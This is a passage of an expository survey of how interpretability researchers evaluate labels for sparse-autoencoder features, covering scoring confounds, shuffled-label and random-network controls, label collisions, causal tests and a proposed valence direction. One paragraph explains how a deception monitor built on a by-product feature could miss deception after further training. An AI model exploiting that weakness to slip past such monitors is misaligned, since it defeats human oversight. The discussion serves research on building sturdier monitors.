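Chen compared rules of this kind with the language models that had produced the stored scores:

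| Test items | Language models | Counting rule, told the number | Counting rule, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 500 features | 0.838 | 0.969 | 0.905 |
| GPT-2, 500 further features | 0.844 | – | 0.902 |
| Gemma 2, 27 tests of 12 features | 0.794 | 0.981 | 0.837 |

For the third column, Chen gave the rule the number of marks in the inactive passages. The rule in the last column has to infer that number, so it answers "no" to whichever passages have the most marks in that test. Chen thought of this version after seeing the first set of results, so the second row, for which Chen fixed the rule in advance, is the fairer test. With only 27 Gemma tests, the gap between 0.837 and 0.794 could easily be due to chance. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction agreed with a fixed version of the scoring program on every item.

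There is a limit to what any such rule can achieve. Let D be the largest difference between how often active passages and inactive passages fall into some set of mark patterns. A rule that uses only the marks can't have a balanced accuracy above

(1 + D) / 2.

If all inactive passages and 10% of active passages have three marks, D is 0.9 and the limit is 0.95. If the two groups have the same distribution of marks, D is 0 and the rule does no better than chance.

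Simulation tests have similar flaws. Neuronpedia cuts its stored passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of active passages. A rule that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. In the five-word example, predicting 1 for the middle word and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.97, higher than that of the scorer given the label.

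The order of passages can also reveal which ones activate a neuron strongly. The test sets that Bills and colleagues released mix strongly activating passages with random ones. Suppose two passages of four tokens have real activations (0, 8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). Predicting 1 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.38, without any information about which token activates the neuron. In the released files, each neuron's five strongest passages come first. On 400 neurons, predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 throughout the rest scored 0.227 on average. GPT-4's predictions, made from the labels without access to the file order, scored 0.160.

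#### Did the language models use these cues?

A rule that beats a language model doesn't show that the model followed it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B produced the stored GPT-2 scores. Neither model accepted active passages less often when they had as many marks as the inactive ones, so the models probably weren't responding to the number of marks. The position of the marks may have influenced Gemini, which accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark. Those passages may also have been harder to judge, although Llama's acceptance rate fell by only 4 points.

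Chen then rebuilt the tests so that marks in inactive passages followed the same distribution as marks in active ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama's changed by only 0.001, so Llama's accuracy did not depend on how the marks were distributed. Testing whether it depended on the label would require changing the label.

### Comparison with a shuffled label

Chen made that comparison for simulation. The new test set had five 64-token windows around an activation and five random windows for each of 49 GPT-2 features, except one feature that had only eight windows in total. The activation windows were cut so that the peak could fall anywhere in them. The rule that predicts activation at the centre token now scored 0.003.

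The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real label had the higher correlation for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

These labels clearly carry some information, but how much is harder to establish. A correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variance in activations. But Jev and Llama read the same labels and passages, so the gap between 0.331 and 0.194 comes entirely from the reader. An explanation score therefore depends on both the label and the reader, so a definition that reports a score should name the reader.

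Chen proposes that researchers publish each explanation score beside the best score that any rule ignoring the label achieves on the same items. The score counts as evidence about the label only if the scorer beats that rule with the real label and fails to beat it with a shuffled one. Because the test is easier to pass if researchers overlook the best rule, it is safer to also remove the cues these rules rely on. Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions and giving both groups the same distribution of marks. For simulation, researchers should separately report how well the scorer ranks tokens within a passage.

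For feature 4,117, the results of a fuzzing test built this way might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| What the scorer reads | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passages and "watermelon" | 0.90 |
| Passages and "tax law", another feature's label | 0.51 |
| Only the marks | 0.50 |
| Passages and "fruit" | 0.89 |

Beating a shuffled label shows only that a label is relevant. For a feature that responds to watermelons, both "watermelon" and "fruit" would pass this test. Ruling out the broader label still requires near negatives, such as examples of other fruits.

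#### What happens to published rankings

Researchers often use explanation scores to compare features or dictionaries, and a flawed test can still rank them correctly. Chen found no proof that the published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores on the stored passages ranked the 49 features much as its scores on the new passages did, with a rank correlation of 0.732. The stored-passage scores had a lower rank correlation, 0.512, with the scores of the centre-token rule. In one published comparison, a dictionary with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher than one with 16,000, and the gap changed by only 0.004 when Chen removed the mark cues.

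This is weak reassurance, because the ranking test was not sensitive. When Chen planted a position cue in half of the features, the test detected no harm in any of the 200 trials. Van der Ben and colleagues had already found that a new draw of passages can reorder the best features, which is a separate reason to distrust small differences.

### Good labels for random features

Even a label that scores higher than every rule and every shuffled label may describe a feature that the model never learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions that constrained either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values. The random versions scored about as well as the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour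 (0.73 against 0.72).

Their other experiment used artificial data with known true features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance in the data. An SAE can therefore rebuild a state fairly accurately from directions that mostly aren't the ones that produced it.

Heap and colleagues (2026) randomised the model instead of the SAE, training SAEs on transformers whose weights were still at their random starting values. Chen reports that the resulting features scored close to those from trained models.

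A label can carry information even when the network is random. Such a network still receives real text, and its internal state depends on which words occur. A feature in it could be active only on the word "coffee". The label "the word 'coffee'" would then be accurate, and a reader could use it to predict the feature's activity. Similarly, Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most of the random directions they examined in BERT, and some of those patterns may well have been real properties of the sentences.

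If random features score nearly as high, a high average score is no evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model acquired in training. An explanation score supports only the claim that the words match the activations. That may be enough for a search tool, but finding out what the model has learned requires running the same labelling and scoring on an SAE for an untrained copy of the model and comparing the results.

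For a single feature, the type of concept matters more than the average. An untrained network could easily have a feature for the English word "watermelon". It would be much less likely to have one that responded to *sandía* and to descriptions that avoid the fruit's name, but not to watermarks. The difficult positive examples therefore also help rule out a random feature.

### One label for many features

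A label can fit its feature perfectly and fit a hundred others equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels in a collection that Marks and colleagues had released. Experts had written the labels by hand for features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Among 722 features, McCann found only 235 different labels. Some 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". (The counts that McCann gives for the two models add up to 746 rather than 722, after allowing for one duplicate.)

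McCann measures, in bits, how much a label helps identify its feature. Picking out one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. A label that *c* features share leaves log₂ *c* bits unresolved, which is 6.66 bits for "plural nouns" and zero for a unique label. The average over all features is 2.85 bits, so the labels resolve 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70%. The average remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

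Simulation, detection and fuzzing can't reveal this, because they test each feature on its own. All 101 "plural nouns" features could have excellent scores.

McCann suggests two corrections. The one that takes less work divides a feature's score by the number of features with the same label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.95/101, or about 0.009. This greatly lowers the score of an accurate label. It is also easy to evade, since adding each feature's number to its label would make every label unique without describing the concept any better.

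#### A discrimination score, worked through

The other correction, a discrimination score, is more useful. It tests whether the label helps a reader tell a feature from its closest neighbours, the features most often active on the same texts. To find these neighbours, McCann calculates the similarity of two features by dividing the number of texts on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. Suppose feature 4,117 is active on 100 texts, feature 9,030 on 80, and both on 60. At least one is active on 120 texts, so their similarity is 60/120 = 0.5.

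Both features have the label "watermelon". But 4,117 responds mainly to watermelon as food, and 9,030 mainly to watermelon as a crop. The tester sets aside the 60 shared texts and makes pairs from the rest. Each pair has one text on which only 4,117 is active and one on which only 9,030 is. A scorer reads the label and estimates how likely each text is to activate 4,117. The score is the share of pairs in which the right text gets the higher estimate:

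| Only 4,117 active | Only 9,030 active | Estimates from "watermelon" | Estimates from "watermelon as food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feta salad | Sowing seeds | 0.96 and 0.97 | 0.95 and 0.10 |
| Picnic | Treating mildew | 0.95 and 0.94 | 0.90 and 0.05 |
| Juice bar | Watering a field | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.10 |
| Market stall | Harvest | 0.94 and 0.96 | 0.60 and 0.70 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

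The label "watermelon" scores 0.50, which is chance, and "watermelon as food" scores 0.75. A real test would average over several neighbours. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would need 64 estimates per feature.

McCann proposes the method but does not test it on a scorer. McCann expects a label that fits both features equally well to score about 0.5, but the formula counts ties as failures, so a scorer that gave every text 0.95 would get zero. Counting each tie as half a success would fix this.

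#### Does a label have to identify one feature?

A model may represent the same concept in many layers, because each layer passes information on to the next. If two features in different layers both track plural nouns, "plural nouns" is the right label for both. Researchers can tell them apart by layer and feature number.

SAE features in different layers can share a label, because the label names a concept and the feature's number identifies the component. McCann objects that each feature belongs to a single layer, so features with the same label in different layers must be distinct. They are distinct components, but they can still represent the same concept, just as two thermometers in different rooms both measure temperature. Picking out one feature in a dictionary of 34 million takes about 25 bits, and a three-word label shouldn't be expected to do that.

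This reply doesn't cover all the repeated labels. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 46 each appear in only one layer. Ten features in a single location (one component of one layer) had the label "she", and nine in a single location had the label "he". The 101 "plural nouns" features occupy 18 locations, so at least one location contains six or more of them.

The experts' notes also show that some of these features differ. They describe one "plural nouns" feature as active in algebra, another as active in scientific text, and others as predicting forms such as "are" and "were". These features could have been given more specific labels, but someone who sees only the short label can't tell them apart.

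Features in different layers can share a label without representing the same concept. The two features that Ronge and colleagues tested had nearly the same label, but one tracked coffee in three languages and the other was active on "coffin". The discrimination score is therefore most useful within a layer. If the neighbours came from other layers, a copy of the feature one layer later could lower the score of a correct label. Across layers, the better test is whether two features with the same label activate on the same positive examples and stay inactive on the same near negatives.

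The 70% figure may not apply to whole dictionaries. Nearly all of the most common labels in the collection concern grammatical number or gender, so its features are probably more alike than a random selection, and their labels would overlap more. But McCann counted only exact matches, which misses the overlap between labels such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (plural noun phrases). McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much as the experts' do, but has not measured this.

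### Labels generated from internal states

Some newer methods describe a feature directly from the numbers inside a model instead of summarising passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to label a feature from its direction alone. The model reads a fixed prompt for an explanation. At one layer, the program adds a scaled copy of the feature's direction to the model's internal state, and the later layers turn the result into a short label. Meng and colleagues trained those later layers on up to 48,000 features with Neuronpedia labels, after using another language model to filter out poor labels.

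They then measured how often a language-model judge found that the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. Their best system, built on a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, reached 52.3% on 1,000 features that met the same quality standard as the training data, and 56.1% on 1,000 features that met a stricter standard. The highest result, 80.5%, was for 200 strict-standard features from the start of the dictionary, which the SAE's training prioritizes. Before the extra training, the same model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for at most 2.5% of the features in any set.

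The new labels therefore depend systematically on the direction. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a new label can match Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's labels are themselves guesses based on the strongest passages. If those labels often name a concept when the feature responds only to a string of letters, a system trained on them may learn to make the same error. In some cases where the labels disagree, the new one is better. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new system labelled it "forever", which was consistently the word with the highest activation. Comparing the labels' explanation scores on the same fresh passages would be a better test than measuring agreement.

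#### Descriptions of a whole state

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic for explaining a whole internal state rather than one feature. One language model receives the state at a single token and writes a few paragraphs about it, and a second reconstructs the state from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair only for accurate reconstruction, with a penalty that helps keep the text readable. The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the states.

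This looks like an ideal test of whether words carry information, since the second model has only the words to work from. The two models train together, so they could develop a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt state only slightly.

The words of a label can carry information and still be false. The descriptions often mention details that aren't in the input, such as a particular king when the text is about his dynasty. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the rebuilt state more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check single claims.

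*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) shows how far accuracy of rebuilding and truth can come apart. Before the main training, the first model learns to imitate summaries of text snippets written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. The experimenters trained two systems on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from statements that Claude had been told to make false. Claude then judged the claims that each system made about 1,000 new texts:

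| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

The second system rebuilt the states almost as well, though nearly all its claims were wrong. The main training had also made the first system less truthful, lowering its share of plausible claims from 21% at the start. A few correct details probably account for most of the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything else up, and a system that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which described the last token, still explained 67% of the variance.

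Training did remove useless words. In another experiment, every starting summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of the main training. A fixed sentence doesn't help the second model rebuild a state, but a false claim that varies with the input can, because the model can learn which states the claim goes with.

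These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, and larger systems make more accurate claims. The same experimenters report that the version Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Yet it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either of the small systems. All of these figures are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The rate for claims about what the model is planning or suspects could be higher or lower.

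The descriptions have still been a useful source of hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from slight cues, that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They found some, which confirmed the idea.

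A description of a state is not a label for a feature, but someone could make a label for feature 4,117 by collecting the descriptions at the tokens where it is most active and summarising what they have in common. The label would need the same comparisons with shuffled labels and similar features as any other.

Anthropic is similarly cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its interpretability team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal state. Some of Anthropic's monitors already use tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team does not yet trust these tools enough to make them its main safeguard.

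## Whether the label describes the feature's effect on the model

A label can perfectly predict when a feature is active and still misdescribe its effect on the model. Suppose a feature is active whenever a text mentions watermelon and never otherwise. Amplifying it might make "seeds", "juice" or "salad" more likely, but not "watermelon" itself, because a language model predicts the next token and those words follow "watermelon" more often than a second "watermelon" does. Someone relying on the label might instead expect the model to write about watermelon.

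An input-side label describes what activates a feature, and an output-side label describes what the feature makes the model do. For feature 4,117, the input-side label would be "watermelon" and the output-side label "words that follow 'watermelon'".

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports a feature in Gemma 2 that was active on the word "primary", but strongly amplifying it made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active on text about business and competition and made the model more likely to write about war. The two descriptions fit together because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but this would be hard to guess from either description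 alone.

An SAE stores a feature's input side in the encoder's weights and its output side in the decoder's direction, so the two can differ. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) therefore treat a feature as the pair.

### Removing, amplifying and swapping

A feature with activation f and direction d contributes f × d to the state. Removing the feature subtracts this contribution, which is 8d if the activation is 8. Amplifying it adds a multiple of d, whether or not the feature was active. Swapping replaces f with the feature's activation on another text. For feature 4,117, the three interventions might look like this:

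| Intervention | Text the model reads | Expected result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | "The flesh of a ripe watermelon is" | "red" becomes less likely | The model uses the feature for this answer |
| Amplify the feature | "In my experience," | The model writes about watermelon | The feature can push the output towards the fruit |
| Swap in its activation from a watermelon text | "The flesh of a ripe cantaloupe is" | "orange" changes to "red" | The feature's value determines which fruit the answer is about |

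Negative results are harder to interpret. Removing the feature might have no effect because another feature also represents watermelon, and the swap might fail because a cantaloupe feature is still active.

Positive results need controls because almost any large change to the state will change the output. The basic control is a change of the same size in a random direction. Liu and Deng used a stricter control by removing a different feature that was active at the same token and had a direction of matching length. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, uses control features that are active about as often as the one under test.

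The SAE is another source of error because its rebuilt state differs slightly from the original. Replacing the original with the rebuilt state therefore changes the output even when no feature is removed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) exclude this error by comparing two rebuilt states, one with the feature and one without.

An intervention can also change things it should not. Hoang and colleagues take one task from RAVEL, a benchmark that checks whether copying part of the internal state from a sentence about Tokyo makes the model place Paris in Japan. The model's answers about Paris's language and continent should stay the same. Similarly, removing feature 4,117 should affect answers about watermelons but not cantaloupes.

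Finally, the output has to remain readable, because a count of target words alone would give the highest score to text that only repeated them. Arad and colleagues chose each feature's steering strength using the number of target words divided by the text's perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. At the chosen strength, a feature for hair produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, while at a higher strength it produced only the word "hair" repeatedly.

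### High scores without causal effects

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using the labels that Bills and colleagues had generated for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first tested whether the labels predicted activity, sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test sentences that contained the concept in its label, and 50% of the test sentences that activated the neuron contained that concept. (The paper calls these figures precision and recall respectively, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on one about Philadelphia.

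Huang and colleagues then tested causal effects by swapping activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model outputs 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, giving those neurons the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the output to 2001. Other tasks involved verb tenses, unit conversions and capital cities. For each task, they chose neurons in three ways: at random, by the score of a relevant label, or by how closely the neuron's activity followed the concept in the test inputs.

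Neurons chosen by label score had about as much effect as random ones on every task except numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by their activity had far more effect on every task, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect. So some neurons did carry the concepts, but someone relying on the labels would not have found them.

The test may have been harder for neuron labels to pass than it would be for SAE feature labels. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, and even the best small groups contained hundreds of neurons. If no single neuron had a large causal effect, a label for one neuron could hardly describe such an effect.

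### Labels drawn from the output

A researcher can get an output-side label from the feature's direction alone. In its last step, a language model multiplies its state by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied this matrix directly to a feature's direction and asked a language model to describe the 50 tokens with the highest logits and the 50 with the lowest. They also amplified the feature on 32 random snippets and used the tokens whose logits changed most for the description.

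To test each label, its feature and two random features were amplified in turn while the model continued prompts such as "I think". The strengths were adjusted so that each feature changed the model's predictions by the same amount. A second language model then read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so random guessing would be right one time in three. For one group of Gemma 2 features, it picked correctly 49% of the time with labels based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly, and 56% with labels based on the feature's direction. Labels based on passages were better at predicting which sentences would activate a feature. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

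Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features where both had passed. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described complementary aspects, as with "war", and in another 23% the output-side label was more general. In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation. Some of those may be mistakes, because a wrong label could pass the output test by luck.

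They also used output-side labels to look for texts that would activate "dead" features, which had never been active on the original data. They activated 62% of the dead features in one part of the network and 9% in another. This is weak support for the labels, because most of the successful prompts were just the marker that opens a text followed by a single vocabulary token, and sentences written from the labels worked much less often.

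#### Which features have an effect worth describing

Arad and colleagues gave 100 features per layer in two Gemma 2 models an input score, for how well each feature matched the tokens that activated it, and an output score, for how well it matched the tokens it promoted. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores, those in the last third tended to have high output scores, and few scored high on both. Selecting features with high output scores improved steering on *AxBench* from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The nearly threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores published with the benchmark. Asking the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07.

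Liu and Deng tried to read the input and output sides of each feature from the weights, without using any text. They compared the feature's encoder weights with the model's input tokens, and its direction with the output tokens. They counted a feature as "semantic" if its ten best tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met this definition on the output side. In Llama 3.1, features in early layers met it mainly on the input side, and features in late layers mainly on the output side.

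Liu and Deng then removed up to 100 semantic features per layer and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. This change was larger than the change from removing a matched control in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The selection method partly explains this result, since they had chosen features whose directions pointed at particular tokens. But the result also shows that later layers did not cancel the effect.

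Other features mattered because of their effect on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Liu and Deng had identified some features as influencing what a token attends to. In each test, removing these features changed the attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a control. A list of promoted words would not show this effect.

The effect of some features also depends on the context. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Few features had a consistent effect. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, came closest, although their effects usually varied in several ways. The effects of features involved in copying a word from earlier in the text varied the most, as expected, since the word to copy is different each time. An accurate output-side label for such a feature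 would have to name the operation, for example "helps repeat an earlier word".

#### Interventions and input-side labels

Interventions can also help people identify what activates a feature, though perhaps less than negative examples do. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied image models in which a feature for the presence of a pattern and a feature for its density could be active on nearly the same photos. They changed a feature's activation and turned the altered state back into a picture. A language model then used this evidence to predict which of two new photos would activate the feature more.

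On bird photos, with one of the image models, it was right 66.3% of the time when given only the photos with the highest activations. Adding the altered pictures raised its accuracy to 68.2%, adding photos with low activations raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%. On a collection of general photos, the altered pictures sometimes made the predictions worse.

### Predicting an effect from activations

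Testing every feature by intervention takes a lot of compute, so researchers often choose features whose activations vary with the model's output. Guo and colleagues use the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" to show how this can go wrong. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this changed the model's state much less.

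Suppose two numbers in a model's state are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. In ordinary text, the first number predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing it alone has no effect. More text would not show which number affects the output, because the two never differ.

The model's gradient, g, does reveal the difference. It gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the state, and a single backward pass through the model computes all of these rates. The predicted effect of removing a feature is

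−f × (d·g),

added up over the tokens. If the activation f is 8 and d·g is 0.05, the log-probability of the answer should fall by 0.4, which makes the answer about a third less likely. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) also uses gradients to choose features for steering.

Across eleven tasks and four model-SAE pairs, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change for 91% to 97% of the feature removals that had an effect. Probes did far worse, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probes read only the last token, where many of the features were never active. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's estimate was badly off for most features, so anyone who plans to steer that strongly needs to test at that strength.

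### A direction for good and bad outcomes

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested in detail one interpretation of a direction that seemed to track valence, meaning how good or bad something is. Researchers have proposed similar directions as possible indicators of AI welfare, so the label could have serious consequences.

A language model (mainly Qwen3-4B) moves through a maze described in text. During each run, an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In some runs, the model gets a message three moves earlier saying where the wind will take it. Each of these runs is paired with one that has the same maze and wind but no message. To find the direction, Li and colleagues subtracted the model's average state after bad outcomes from its average state after good ones. They then used four kinds of evidence to test whether the direction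 measures the valence of the outcome that occurred.

**Convergent evidence** shows that different ways of measuring the same thing agree. After the wind, the model received the score change either as a number or as a sentence. A direction fitted on numbers had an AUROC of 0.670 on new mazes with numbers and 0.648 on mazes with sentences. It therefore kept about 87% of its advantage over chance (0.5), and at least as much in the three other models. This means the direction doesn't depend on the exact wording, although an AUROC of 0.67 is a weak signal.

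**Discriminant evidence** shows that a measure is unaffected by things that should be irrelevant. If the measure depends only on the actual outcome, an earlier announcement should make no difference once the model has received the score. But when a direction was fitted on announced runs, its AUROC fell from 0.830 on those runs to 0.580 on unannounced ones, keeping 24% of its advantage over chance. Li and colleagues also edited recorded runs. Replacing the announcement with its opposite reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes, while replacing the report of where the model landed reduced it by only 18%.

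**Nomological evidence** shows that a measure relates to other quantities as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues expected the gap between good and bad outcomes to grow as an announced event approached. The gap grew by 0.15 standard deviations in Qwen3-4B but shrank in Gemma 3. They also expected the direction to help predict how many points were still to come. It supplied about 3% of the predictive power, below their 10% threshold for a substantial contribution.

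**Causal evidence** shows that the model's behaviour depends on the direction, not just that steering works. When Li and colleagues shifted the state along the direction by as much as a bad announcement typically does, 3.8% of moves changed, compared with at most 1% for each of eight random directions of the same size. But a real bad announcement changed about 41% of moves, and removing the direction only reduced the difference in behaviour between good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303. Most of the announcement's effect must have reached the model's moves by another route, which could include the same information at earlier tokens, because the removal affected only the current token at one layer.

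Li and colleagues repeated the tests after training the model on mazes with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour:

| Test on Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage kept from numbers to sentences | 87% | 97% |
| Advantage kept from announced to unannounced runs | 24% | 40% |
| Share of the power to predict future points | 3% | 38% |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect after removal at three layers | 2% | 19% |

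After training, the direction was much more closely related to future points, and the model's moves depended on it more. The direction was still sensitive to how the model had learned of the outcome. These changes come from a single training run, so their size could differ in another run.

The results count against the label "valence of the actual outcome", but not against every use of "valence". Some theories of emotion hold that valence depends on expectations, so an expected loss and a sudden one should differ in valence. The direction's sensitivity to announcements fits those theories. Anyone who wants to call the direction "valence" should choose a meaning before running the test, because the same result supports one meaning and refutes the other. A welfare monitor based on this direction would give different readings for identical outcomes.

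### Why steering does not identify the concept

A steering direction can work because of one of its components, even if it mostly represents something else. Suppose a model represents watermelon and summer by perpendicular directions, and someone steers with

0.6 × watermelon + 0.8 × summer.

Adding 10 units of this direction adds 6 units of watermelon and 8 of summer. If 5 units of watermelon are enough to make the model mention the fruit, the steering succeeds, and the direction may get the label "watermelon" although it points more towards summer. Checking for off-target effects, such as more mentions of beaches and sunscreen, would expose the error.

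Steering can also put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Li and colleagues point out that an intervention may activate a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally. The output would really change, but this would reveal little about how the model usually produces that output. Another reason for caution is that the partly random SAEs of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues edited a model's behaviour about as well as trained ones.

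### Does a usable label need causal evidence?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues for a strict standard and separates claims into three levels. An associational claim is that a feature's activity correlates with a concept. An interventional claim is that changing the feature changes the output, on average, over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for example that the model would not have recommended feta in this answer if feature 4,117 had been inactive.

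Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. By this standard, a good explanation score supports only an associational claim. Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output under the tested conditions, but not that the model itself uses the direction to represent the concept. In the paper's pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, annotators judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This doesn't mean half the findings were wrong, since researchers may use verbs such as "encodes" more loosely than the annotators assumed.

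The paper also presents the opposing view of Nanda and colleagues (2025), who judge interpretability methods by their success on practical tasks that stand in for the final goal. On this view, a feature that reliably finds watermelon recipes is useful regardless of how the model uses it. The paper replies that success on the tested data may not carry over to new data, and cites the SAE probes that failed when the text changed.

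The risk of failure on new inputs is real, but causal tests don't remove it, because they also use particular prompts. The paper mentions model edits that fail when someone rephrases the question and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar text. For a detector, testing on new sources measures the risk more directly. The paper also acknowledges that classification needs the weakest guarantee, steering a stronger one, and editing a single piece of knowledge the strongest.

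Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider statistical scores useful for finding candidate features, but want claims about an intervention to be supported by evidence about that intervention. By this standard, a filter for watermelon recipes would need only a known sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The claim that the model recommended feta *because* it had recognised a watermelon would need at least a removal test, with controls, on that prompt.

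Causal evidence is worth the effort for any monitor that people intend to keep using as the model changes, even though a monitor's immediate purpose is detection. A deception monitor, for example, might rely on a feature that is a by-product of the deceptive behaviour and plays no part in producing it. Further training could then remove the feature and leave the behaviour intact, so the monitor would miss the deception. This is less likely if the behaviour depends on the feature.

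## Teaching the concept to a person or another model

A definition is of little use if other people can't apply it to new passages, even when there is good causal evidence for it. A teaching test measures whether they can, and how much of their success comes from the definition.

For feature 4,117, the tester could give 40 people 50 passages and ask which ones activate the feature above 2. Half of the group then studies the definition of 4,117, while the other half spends the same time on the definition of an unrelated feature. Finally, everyone sorts 50 new passages, including some about cantaloupes, watercolours and watermelon-flavoured chewing gum. The results might be (the numbers are invented):

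| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied feature 4,117 | 62% | 88% | 26 points |
| Studied an unrelated feature | 61% | 70% | 9 points |

Practice on an unrelated feature raised the score by 9 points, perhaps because people got used to the task. The definition of feature 4,117 therefore added about 17 points (26 − 9). The first measurement is necessary because most people already know what a watermelon is, and much of the 88% therefore reflects prior knowledge. The final passages have to be new, as in tests of labels and probes.

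The learner can also be another neural network, and one study of chess taught the same kind of concept to both networks and people.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players might lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They later published the raw scores in a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

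#### Finding the directions

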